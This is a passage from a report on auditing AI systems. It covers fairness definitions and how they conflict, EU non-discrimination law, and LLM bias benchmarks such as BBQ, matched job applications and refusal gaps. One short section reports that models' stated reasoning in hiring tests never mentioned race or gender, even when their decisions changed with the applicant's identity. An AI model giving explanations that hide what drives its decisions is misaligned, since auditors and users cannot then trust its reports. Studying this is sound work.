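Logs also rarely show what the user did next, and the company that holds them usually decides which questions to study. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, used logs to compare a symptom questionnaire with a conversational version of it. Infermedica, where members of the team work, makes both.

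**Field trials** can show cause and effect because they assign people to different versions at random. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared three versions of a Google chatbot that differed only in their system prompts. Outsiders can't change the prompt inside Google's app, but they can build their own chat interface, as Bean and colleagues did. They paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in all, before fees, staff and the doctors' time. Even a limited audit of a frontier model may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, far more than these payments, so expense is a weak reason not to test with people. Delay is a more serious drawback, since providers may replace the model before the results come out. Trials also miss people who don't volunteer, and most are too small to catch rare harms.

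Incident reports are cheap to collect and can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a US database of vaccine side effects, which helped reveal cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination and led to new advice for young men. But the number of reports doesn't show how often a system fails. Forty reports about a chatbot could reflect forty failures or forty thousand, and a popular chatbot may attract more reports than a more dangerous one with fewer users. People are also unlikely to report bad medical advice that sounded sensible, especially if they recovered anyway.

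**Donated conversations** let researchers study real use without the provider's permission. For *More than Decision Support* (2026), patients kept a diary and shared links to their chats or screenshots. They also explained why they had asked, how they felt afterwards and, if they had also seen a doctor, why they consulted both. Chat logs contain little of this information. The method takes a lot of participants' time, and they may leave out their most embarrassing conversations.

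**Monitoring after release** repeats measurements to catch changes in the system or its users. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes treating monitoring as a statistical problem, in which the auditor sets a limit and keeps estimating the risk that the system exceeds it. The auditor may learn the correct answer late or never, for example when a user doesn't report a diagnosis. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If a weekly check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the weeks are independent, a properly working system has a 93 percent chance of triggering at least one within a year. A monitoring plan therefore has to state how it corrects for repeated checks, or the provider will learn to ignore the alarms.

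Privacy also limits how far others can check the results. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) describes a triage test based on hospital records whose licence forbids sharing the clinical content. Its makers withheld the test conversations but published the case numbers and settings, so researchers with permission to use the records can recreate the conversations. Auditors who work with usage logs could similarly publish their sampling and scoring rules and let a regulator rerun them on the provider's premises.

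### NIST's ARIA programme

Through its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to combine tests of models with evidence from people using them. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports on a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios, called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. Each scenario involved tests of the model, deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and field tests in which people used it normally. NIST then had the conversations annotated and gave the testers questionnaires.

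The programme combines these results in a Contextual Robustness Index, which is meant to measure how well an application keeps working across real settings and users' expectations. *Branching Out* (2025) describes the index as a tree, in which separate measurements feed into scores for each kind of test, and those scores feed into a score for each risk. A reader can therefore trace a bad score back to, say, the field test.

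The pilot doesn't show which applications are safest. *Branching Out* avoids ranking the models because the method does not yet account for measurement uncertainty, which NIST is still working on. The field tests also took place in what NIST calls "pseudo-real world conditions", so they are closer to Bean's experiment than to Google's trial with people discussing their own symptoms. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for such evaluations. An auditor can now follow the general design, but she still has to choose the scenarios and decide what score is good enough.

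### What "representative of real-world use" would mean for markings

The EU's marking code calls for tests "representative of real-world use" but doesn't specify how common each kind of edit is in real use, and the mix of edits greatly affects the result. Suppose a detector finds 95 percent of marked texts after light editing and 30 percent after paraphrasing. The overall detection rate is about 63 percent if half the test texts are paraphrased and half lightly edited, but about 92 percent if only one in 20 is paraphrased. Two providers with identical watermarks could therefore report 63 and 92 percent, and both could call their tests representative.

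Choosing between the figures requires knowing how often people paraphrase AI text before they publish it. Providers can see what their models write but often can't see what happens to it afterwards. Comparing donated drafts with their published versions would give a rough estimate, and the AI Office could then require every provider to test with the same mix of edits. Until it does, providers should report the rate for each kind of edit separately, so that readers can apply their own assumptions about how common each edit is.

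People's understanding of the results is harder to measure. In the code, Bontcheva and colleagues define an effective marking as one whose detection results people can access and understand. They set no numerical measure for this and ask instead for a "user-based assessment", but studies with panels of users are optional. A provider could therefore decide that its results page is clear without formally studying whether people understand it.

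An outsider could run that study much as Bean and colleagues ran theirs. She would give people real detector results and ask what they conclude about each text. If many took "no watermark found" to mean that a person wrote the text, the detector would be misleading its users even when every result was correct.

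## What fairness can mean for a language model

Auditors have no agreed standard of fairness to compare a model's output with, as they do for some medical advice. Doctors mostly agree, for example, that someone with crushing chest pain needs an ambulance. But an auditor and a provider could have every recommendation a hiring tool ever made, know how well each applicant would have done the job, and still disagree about whether the tool is fair.

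### Five definitions

Researchers developed the main definitions of fairness for models that predict one thing about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. These definitions apply directly to a language model that reads job applications, scores them and recommends some applicants for interview. In the formulas below, A is a protected attribute such as sex, X is the rest of the application and S is the score. Ŷ is 1 if the model recommends the applicant, and Y is 1 if the applicant would do the job well. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) is the probability that the model recommends an applicant from group 0.

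Fairness through unawareness is the simplest definition. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, describe it as not explicitly using any protected attribute in the decision:

Ŷ = f(X)

The hiring tool meets this definition if the provider deletes each applicant's sex before the model reads the application. But other details, such as membership of a women's chess team, can reveal it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these "redundant encodings". Leaving the attribute out can even create unfairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one ethnic group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets premiums by car colour alone will overcharge members of this group, while one that also knows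 their ethnicity can correct the error.

Demographic parity requires the same recommendation rate for each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

This requires the fairness gap between men and women to be zero, whatever their abilities. Hardt and colleagues object that a tool could pass by recommending equal proportions of men and women, even if the men were well qualified and the women were unqualified. A perfect tool would fail if a larger share of one group were suitable.

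They propose equalized odds instead:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires that men and women have the same chance of a recommendation when they are equally suitable, whether both are suitable or both are unsuitable. A weaker version, equal opportunity, covers only suitable applicants. A perfectly accurate tool always meets both criteria, but checking them requires knowing who would have done the job well, and employers rarely find that out about people they turned away.

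Calibration concerns what a score means:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1), for every score s

Calibration requires that if 70 percent of the men who score 0.7 would do the job well, the same is true of the women who score 0.7. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) distinguishes this from predictive parity, which requires only that recommended applicants from each group are equally likely to be suitable. A calibrated score can fail predictive parity if one group's recommended applicants tend to score further above the cut-off.

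Counterfactual fairness concerns a single applicant:

P(Ŷ_A←a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_A←a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here a is the applicant's actual sex, a′ is the other sex, and U stands for background factors that sex does not influence, perhaps including talent. A woman must have the same chance of a recommendation as she would if she had been a man all her life. Changing the name on her application is not enough to test this, because as a man she might have studied something else or had no career break. The auditor needs a causal model of how sex affects each part of an application to infer the woman's background factors and work out what she would have written as a man. The auditor then compares the tool's responses to the two applications.

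Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity, a much simpler definition. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replied that two causal models can fit the same data, and even the same experiments, yet classify different tools as counterfactually fair. This answers Rosenblatt's objection, but auditors may have no evidence that favours one causal model over the other.

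### Why the definitions conflict

The best-known dispute over these definitions concerns COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova shows that both could be right, because the following identity links the error rates within any group:

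FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

For the hiring tool, the base rate (p) is the share of a group's applicants who are suitable. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of recommended applicants who are suitable. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of suitable applicants the tool does not recommend, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsuitable applicants it recommends.

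The identity follows from counting. Among N applicants, pN are suitable, and the tool recommends pN(1−FNR) of these suitable applicants. For each one it recommends, it also recommends (1−PPV)/PPV unsuitable applicants on average. The false-positive rate is the number of unsuitable applicants it recommends divided by the total number of unsuitable applicants, (1−p)N.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply. The base rates are 50 and 20 percent, and the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups.

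| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable applicants recommended | 400 | 160 |
| All applicants recommended | 500 | 200 |
| Unsuitable applicants recommended | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The formula gives the same rates, 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for Group 1 and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for Group 2. The tool satisfies predictive parity and equal opportunity, but an unsuitable applicant from Group 1 is four times as likely to get an interview as one from Group 2.

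Suppose the provider improves the tool for Group 1 until the false-positive rate is 5 percent for both groups. The tool now satisfies equalized odds, but 94 percent of the people it recommends from Group 1 are suitable, compared with 80 percent from Group 2. A recruiter who noticed this would have a reason to prefer Group 1.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the tool makes no mistakes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan found a similar conflict for calibrated scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Demographic parity is even harder to reconcile with the others, because a perfect tool would still recommend 500 people from Group 1 and 200 from Group 2.

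Much therefore depends on whether the base rates are right. In the COMPAS data they were 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white ones, but an arrest record is an imperfect measure of crime. Hiring records have similar faults. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) discusses a tool that Amazon developed but says it never used. The tool marked down applications that mentioned women's colleges. Amazon had mostly hired men for technical jobs. If managers had underrated women, the true base rates may have been closer together than the records suggested, and part of the conflict would come from bad data. If society had discouraged women from acquiring technical skills, the difference was real but arguably unjust.

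Weerts and colleagues point out that measured suitability can justify unequal results under equalized odds but not under demographic parity. The identity proves that a provider has to choose between definitions, but it does not determine which one.

### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

Chouldechova's result shows that certain definitions of fairness can't be satisfied together. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that a general-purpose language model can't rigorously satisfy even one non-trivial definition across all its uses. Its four main arguments differ greatly in strength.

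Ordinary text is full of cues to protected attributes. Language models can often guess a writer's age, location and sex from Reddit posts, and removing the cues damages the text. In a story where Alice found South America easy because she grew up in Portugal, deleting Portugal removes the explanation. Outsiders also can't check what a developer has removed, because even companies that release their models' weights publish little about the training data.

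A language model learns about sex and ethnicity in training, but it can still meet Kusner and colleagues' definition of unawareness, which concerns only what a decision uses. A provider could satisfy the definition by removing names and pronouns from applications, and the model could still mark down those that mention a women's chess team. This is a good reason to reject unawareness as a standard of fairness for any model, not just language models.

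Anthis and colleagues also consider fairness to the people who produce content. If someone asks a chatbot for coffee shops in San Francisco, it can give each shop a fair share of attention. If someone asks how to roast coffee beans, it may take the answer from several websites and send visitors to none. All the websites then get zero exposure, so a simple measure of equal exposure would wrongly give the chatbot a perfect score. For this kind of use, an auditor could instead count how often the chatbot credits or pays its sources. The choice between these measures does not affect job applicants.

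The argument about context is much stronger. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know a patient's, so removing this information from a model to make lending fair harms its use in medicine. Populations also differ, and Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that no non-trivial model can be fair on every population it might be used on.

Suppose the hiring tool's false-positive and false-negative rates are both 20 percent for each group, in a region where half of each group is suitable. Four in five of the applicants it recommends from each group are then suitable. In another region, half of Group 1 is still suitable, but only 20 percent of Group 2 is. With the same error rates, only half of the people the tool recommends from Group 2 are suitable, so it no longer has predictive parity even though the tool hasn't changed.

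Testing everything would also be impractical. EU employment law protects six characteristics, which form 15 pairs. Checking each characteristic and each pair for 20 uses in 27 member states would take 11,340 tests, not counting combinations of three.

Part of this argument concerns current methods, though. Anthis and colleagues say developers can't edit a model precisely enough to remove an association for one task and keep it for another. But models also respond to instructions, and Anthis and colleagues accept that models may eventually follow a general instruction to be fair in context. Even if the argument holds, an auditor can still test one hiring tool on applicants for one type of job in one country.

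A system built from fair components can still be unfair. Suppose one model screens CVs, another scores written answers, and applicants must pass both to get an interview. Each model passes half the men and half the women. If the same men pass both, half of the men get an interview. If women's results on the two models are independent, only a quarter of the women do. The process then violates demographic parity even though each model satisfies it. A company that builds a hiring tool therefore can't rely on a fairness certificate for the language model it buys, and has to test the whole process from application to interview.

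Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that a new framework might avoid the problems. "Impossibility" is too strong a word for some of what they show. They make a convincing case against certifying a general-purpose model as fair, but it does not rule out judging the fairness of a tool with a defined use, which they recommend.

### Stating what justifies a difference

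Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, offer a way to define fairness for each use. Their principle, fair equality of chances, has one formula:

Fʰ(b | s, d) = Fʰ(b | s′, d)

Here h is the system, b is a benefit or harm, and F is how the system distributes it. The letters s and s′ stand for any two groups whose difference should not matter, and d is whatever can justify unequal results. For the hiring tool, b is an interview and s is sex. If d is the ability to do the job, the formula becomes equalized odds. If nothing justifies a difference, it becomes demographic parity. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) had already shown that several standard fairness definitions are special cases of equality of opportunity.

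The formula also works for open-ended output. If a chatbot drafts cover letters, b could be the quality of the letter and d the experience the user describes. Truong and colleagues want test designers to say when a harm becomes serious enough to matter. A 1 percent rate of offensive replies might be acceptable for a general assistant but would not be for a mental health service.

An employer and an equality body can now argue about what belongs in d, and people without statistical training can follow that argument more easily. The two may still disagree about factors such as career breaks, which reduce experience that may matter for the job but are more common among women. Truong and colleagues suggest weakening such correlations or setting a threshold for when a factor can justify a difference. The disagreement then becomes about where to set the threshold, and they say that their framework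 does not settle disputes about values.

### When equal treatment is the mistake

Some questions have different right answers for different groups. Under US law, for example, a clothing shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a job applicant who wears a hijab, but not for one who wears a baseball cap. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research has too often treated every difference between groups as bias. They found that 32 of 37 earlier benchmarks rewarded models for ignoring group differences.

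They wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set, the right answer treats the groups differently, and in the other half it treats them alike. If a model correctly distinguishes the groups in c of the first 1,000 questions and wrongly distinguishes them in w of the other 1,000, its scores are:

DiffAware = c/1,000

CtxtAware = c/(c + w)

A model that makes 900 correct distinctions between groups and 600 wrong ones scores 0.9 for difference awareness but 0.6 for contextual awareness. Both scores are necessary because a model could do well on difference awareness by always treating groups differently.

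Two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B, scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on these newer ones. Telling models to avoid bias usually lowered their difference awareness, and some switched from correctly answering that women were overrepresented in an occupation to answering that neither sex was.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can often recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6-Luna, decide whether a difference was relevant before answering the question. This gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. A provider may therefore be able to fix part of the problem with a better prompt.

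The benchmark's answers are open to dispute. Four of the eight sets concern facts, such as what US law permits, but the other four concern values. One of these covers whether employers should make more effort to recruit black or white Americans for a given occupation, and "no additional effort" is a wrong answer where black Americans are underrepresented. Wang and colleagues accept that users may hold other values and advise against averaging scores across the sets. An auditor in Europe would need a different answer key, because EU law allows positive action for disadvantaged groups but does not require it.

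### Direct and indirect discrimination in EU law

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. The other person can be hypothetical, and the employer does not have to intend harm. Apart from a few exceptions, nothing can justify it.

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a "particular disadvantage". An employer can justify such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Weerts and colleagues describe a case in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police applicants as potential indirect discrimination because it excluded far more women than men.

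Discrimination through a proxy can still be direct. The Court treats discrimination because of pregnancy as direct sex discrimination, since pregnancy is inseparable from sex, but it did not consider country of birth inseparable from ethnic origin. A tool that marks down graduates of women's colleges could be discriminating directly or indirectly. If the discrimination is indirect, the employer may be able to defend the tool by pointing to its accuracy.

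The legal concepts correspond only loosely to the statistical definitions:

| Legal question | Closest definition | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tool treat a woman worse because of her sex? | Unawareness, or a comparison that changes only her sex | Removing her sex from the application is no defence if the tool uses an inseparable proxy |
| Does a neutral criterion put women at a particular disadvantage? | Demographic parity | The law does not require equal rates |
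| Can the employer justify the disadvantage? | Equalized odds or calibration, as evidence of accuracy | The criterion must also be necessary, and past hiring data may be biased |

Full counterfactual fairness requires more than the ban on direct discrimination does. The law compares a woman with a man in a comparable situation, whereas Kusner and colleagues compare her with the man she would have been, who may have better qualifications.

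The law also limits how a provider can correct a disparity. Interviewing fewer men would bring a tool closer to demographic parity, but the Court generally requires employers to extend an advantage to the disadvantaged group rather than withdraw it from everyone. Setting a lower cut-off score for women resembles a quota, and the Court has allowed only flexible quotas.

Some disparities an auditor can measure may have no legal remedy. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that EU non-discrimination law protects only a fixed list of grounds. The EU's equality directives do not list income. The EU Court of Justice has also refused to recognise discrimination based on age and sexual orientation combined where the claimant could not prove discrimination on either ground alone.

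### Why there is no legal threshold

The AI Act does not specify how large a gap the law allows. According to *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Article 10 covers biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law already prohibits, so providers have to look to the Court's decisions for guidance.

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) found that the European Court of Justice mostly uses phrases such as "considerably more" or "far more" women than men, whereas US law has a numerical rule of thumb. The figures the Court does mention vary. It found apparent discrimination where women made up 80 percent of the people affected, and in two cases about part-time workers where they made up about 87 and 88 percent. An adviser to the Court thought 60 percent would probably be too low. In another case, 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of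 women met a requirement of two years' employment, and the Court did not think the difference was considerable on its face. These figures also measure different things, since the last pair compares success rates and the others give women's share of the people affected.

This flexibility is justified because a small gap that persists for years can matter more than a large one that soon disappears, and because the seriousness of the harm matters too. Statistics on disability or sexual orientation are also often unavailable, so a strict numerical test could leave some victims without a case. Courts therefore accept other evidence. In the Netherlands, a student complained that exam software often failed to recognise her face, apparently because of her dark skin. The country's human rights institute held in an interim decision that her experience and general research on face recognition were enough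 to make her university prove that it had not discriminated.

But flexibility also lets a provider choose whichever measure makes its tool look best. Wachter and colleagues propose that everyone report one standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, and leave courts to interpret it. This statistic compares groups within categories that might justify a difference, such as the job people applied for.

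Suppose a tool recommends half of all applicants for one job and a tenth for another, at the same rates for men and women. If 800 of 1,000 men but only 200 of 1,000 women apply for the first job, and the rest apply for the second, the tool recommends 42 percent of men and 18 percent of women overall. A court could accept the choice of job as an explanation for the gap, or it could ask why so few women applied for the first one.

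## How fairness is measured in language models, and why results disagree

An auditor can calculate conditional demographic disparity from a list of applicants and a tool's recommendations. A language model has no such list, so the auditor has to decide what to ask it and how to score its answers. Researchers have tried multiple-choice questions, matched job applications, open-ended requests from different users, and requests that a model might refuse. The same model can do well on some tests and badly on others, and rewording the prompt can also change the result.

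### Multiple-choice questions

The best-known fairness benchmark is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which covers nine demographic categories. An item in its style might say that a rich man and a poor man were in a shop, then ask which of them stole something. The model can answer "the rich man", "the poor man" or "can't be determined". The correct answer is "can't be determined", because the item doesn't say who did it. Another version adds that a camera filmed the rich man hiding a watch in his coat. The correct answer is then "the rich man".

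BBQ's bias score measures how often the model's guesses follow the stereotype:

s = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype ÷ answers that name a person) − 1

The score is 1 if every answer that names someone fits the stereotype, 0 if half of them do and −1 if none do. For items with too little information to answer, researchers multiply the score by the share of wrong answers, because a model that rarely guesses does less harm. Suppose a model names a person in 50 of 1,000 such items, and 40 of those answers fit the stereotype. The initial score is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and multiplying it by the 5 percent error rate gives a final score of 0.03.

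*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models on BBQ. When information was missing, the models mostly gave the right answer, which left few wrong answers to measure bias from. Studies also calculate the bias score in different ways, so a lower published score may reflect a different formula rather than a fairer model.

A more basic objection is that the questions are artificial. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) call such benchmarks "trick tests" and can imagine few cases in which a real user would ask a model to guess whether a girl or a boy is better at maths.

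### Matched job applications

Economists developed this kind of counterfactual test by sending fictitious applications to real employers. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 83,000 applications in which distinctively Black names lowered the employer reply rate by 2.1 percentage points.

To test a language model, the researcher submits the same application twice and changes only the name. For example, the model might get identical applications from Emily and Lakisha and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real US job postings, or 24,024 pairs in all. Only pairs with different answers affect the gap between the two groups' rates of "yes" answers. GPT-3.5 answered "yes" to only the applicant with the White-sounding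 name in 953 pairs and to only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap was therefore (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-sounding names.

The test is simple to score and close to the legal question of whether an employer treats similar people differently. Its weaknesses are that a name indicates more than a person's sex or ethnicity, and that the rest of the prompt may not resemble the one an employer uses.

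### Open-ended replies to different users

A chatbot can also treat its users unequally. Suppose a man and a woman with the same job offer each ask a chatbot what salary to request. If both replies contain a figure, a tester can compare them. Most replies don't contain one, so the tester has to count particular words, look for words on a prepared list, or have another model judge the text.

Keita and colleagues counted adjectives in short hiring recommendations that models wrote for matched résumés. The models used more adjectives of warmth for women and more adjectives of agency, such as "assertive", for men. But the women's résumés contained words like "empathetic" and the men's contained words like "decisive". The difference shrank sharply once the researchers removed the words they had added to the résumés, which suggests that much of it came from the models repeating those words.

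Real users also differ in how they write, so a test that changes only the user's name will miss any difference in how the model responds to dialect or poor spelling.

### Refusals

A tester might ask a model for a comic sketch about a Christian wedding and then for one about a Muslim wedding. If the model refuses 3 percent of such requests about Christians and 15 percent of those about Muslims, the refusal gap is 12 percentage points.

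*Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026) cites Khorramrouz and Levy's finding that the rate and style of refusals vary with gender, nationality, religion and sexual orientation. Many audits discard refusals as missing data, so a provider could improve its stereotype score in these audits by making the model refuse to discuss a group at all.

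Refusals are also hard to recognise automatically. Vladimirova and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I can't" and "sorry", and flagged only two of 3,200 replies as refusals. Both were replies to requests for a story, so the search may have picked up a character's apology instead of a refusal.

### One model, opposite verdicts

Those 3,200 replies come from an experiment by Vladimirova and colleagues on how far the choice of prompt can determine an audit's result. They tested one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each prompt described a man or woman who was Christian or Muslim and worked, or wanted to work, as a CEO, nurse, engineer or teacher. The model had to write a profile of a job applicant, a story, a bulleted list about an incident at work, or a human resources (HR) memo assessing a candidate. For example, one prompt was for a brief story about "a woman who is Muslim" during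 her first week as an engineer.

The researchers used 320 prompts, covering every combination of four groups, four jobs, four kinds of request and five wordings of each request. They ran every prompt at two temperatures (the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are) and with five random seeds.

They counted a reply as stereotyped if it contained any of 12 words, including "submissive", "aggressive", "emotional" and "quiet". They flagged any group in which more than 5 percent of replies were stereotyped. Each percentage below is based on 200 replies.

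| Request | Christian men | Muslim men | Christian women | Muslim women | Groups flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 21.0% | 23.0% | 18.5% | 13.5% | 4 |
| Incident at work | 4.0% | 13.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 2 |
| Applicant profile | 6.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 1 |
| HR memo | 0.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0 |

An auditor would have flagged every group if they had asked only for stories, but none if they had asked only for HR memos. The ranking of the groups also depends on the type of text. Christian men have the highest rate in applicant profiles and the lowest in HR memos.

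The results also vary with temperature and chance. In HR memos about Muslim men, the rate was 7 percent at the lower temperature and 1 percent at the higher one, so an auditor who used only the lower setting would also have flagged these memos. With the same prompts, the rate for the worst-scoring group ranged from 9.4 to 12.5 percent across the five seeds.

The experiment is better evidence about audits than about Qwen. The scorer counts a listed word wherever it appears, so "quiet" counts as a stereotype whether it describes a morning or a Muslim woman. Stories are also about 20 to 30 percent longer than the other replies and use more descriptive language. The high rates for all four groups may therefore reflect how stories are written more than prejudice. The HR memos are not clearly free of stereotyping either, since a measured rate of 4 percent in 200 replies is compatible with a true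 rate of about 2 to 8 percent.

A smaller experiment with a model from Mistral is less convincing. The model had to guess whether Philippe or Elena was the manager, given irrelevant facts such as Elena's liking for birdwatching. In one version of the question, it chose Elena in 50 percent of replies and Philippe in 26 percent at the lower temperature, and Elena in 26 percent and Philippe in 28 percent at the higher one. Vladimirova and colleagues say that the verdict flips, but Philippe's lead is a single reply out of 50, so it would be safer to say that Elena's lead disappeared.

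### Fairness Cards

Vladimirova and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a generative model is fair, or fairer than before, should publish a Fairness Card describing how they tested it. They filled one in for their own experiment:

| Field | Entry for the Qwen experiment |
|---|---|
| System | The model's weights alone, with a one-line system prompt and no filters |
| Intended use | Showing how prompts affect results; not hiring, credit or medical decisions |
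| Harms | Stereotyped or demeaning words, and unequal refusals; not who gets a job |
| Groups | Christian and Muslim men and women, as stated in the prompt |
| Procedure | All 320 prompts, both temperatures and the five seeds; refusals counted, not discarded |
| Scoring | Published word lists; a failure if any group exceeds 5 percent with any kind of request |

The full format also covers what the provider has done to reduce bias, how much those steps reduced quality, and how the provider will monitor the system after release. Academic papers could use a shorter card. A provider selling a product would have to describe the filters and system prompt as well as the model.

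The technical reports for Mixtral and GPT-5 mention the bias benchmark BBQ, but Vladimirova and colleagues consider such evidence hard to compare because the reports give too little detail about the tests. They cite DeepSeek 3's report as having little or no explicit discussion of bias.

One objection is that cards would encourage box-ticking and make tests look more objective than they are. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that a card standardises what testers disclose without defining what counts as fair, and they accept that a provider could still choose prompts that make its model look good. Others would rather spend the effort on better training data, but without a record of the test, nobody can tell whether measured bias fell because the data improved or because the tester changed the prompts.

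That reply is partly persuasive. A card would show that a provider had tested only HR memos, and a critic could then test the stories. But neither could learn from the card which kind of request matters for the product on sale. The card for Qwen avoids contradictory verdicts only because its rule covers all four kinds of request, and the model fails under that rule.

### Whether benchmarks predict behaviour in realistic tasks

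Lum and colleagues checked whether the model that does best on trick tests also does best on tasks people might actually give it. The trick tests included sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", and the model had to say who "he" was. The realistic tasks were writing bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given job, profiles of imaginary product users, and reading exercises for people learning English.

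They used 40 occupations and measured bias in three ways. If pₘ is the share of texts about an occupation that feature a man, and p_f the share that feature a woman, then:

- **Neutrality** is the average of |pₘ − p_f|, the distance from an even split.
- **Skew** is the average of pₘ − p_f, the overall tilt towards men.
- **Stereotype** is the average difference between the share of texts that match the occupation's usual sex and the share that don't.

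These measures can give conflicting results for the same stories. If a model's stories contain equal numbers of nurses and engineers, and every nurse is a woman and every engineer is a man, its skew is 0, the best possible score, but its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 1, the worst possible.

Among three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three trick tests, but it was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of measure and realistic task. A model picked at random would be the least biased in three of the nine on average. The results for four Google models were similar. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a good result for bedtime stories was little help in predicting the result for reading exercises.

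Lum and colleagues tested seven models from 2023 for one kind of bias, which is a narrow basis for a general conclusion, and they wrote the "realistic" prompts themselves instead of collecting them from users. However, Keita and colleagues cite a later study by Sorokovikova and others (2025) that supports the same conclusion. It found negligible bias in benchmark answers but pronounced bias in advice on salary negotiations. A good BBQ score is therefore weak evidence that a hiring tool built on the model is fair.

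### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

Even a hiring test can be too artificial. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) builds on earlier experiments in which a simple instruction not to discriminate removed nearly all bias. Karvonen and Marks tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 111 information technology résumés. When the prompt was simple and included such an instruction, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

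They then added the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta's page, the three commercial models recommended Black applicants for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White applicants with the same résumé. The gap for an open Mistral model rose from 2 to 11 points. Across all tests, gaps reached 12 points, and any bias favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

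Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Their reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent identity. An auditor who read the models' explanations instead of comparing their decisions would have missed the bias.

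### Why hiring experiments point in different directions

Two large experiments from 2026 seem to contradict each other about women.

| Experiment | Models | What changes | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | 8 | Name or college, with varying detail about the employer | Interview, yes or no | Up to 12 points in favour of Black applicants and women |
| Gao, Jiang and Yan | 14 for race, 13 for sex | Name | Interview, yes or no | GPT-3.5 favours White applicants and men; later models show no gap or the reverse |
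| Keita and colleagues | 5 | Name, title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive phrases | Salary estimate | Men's estimates 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher |

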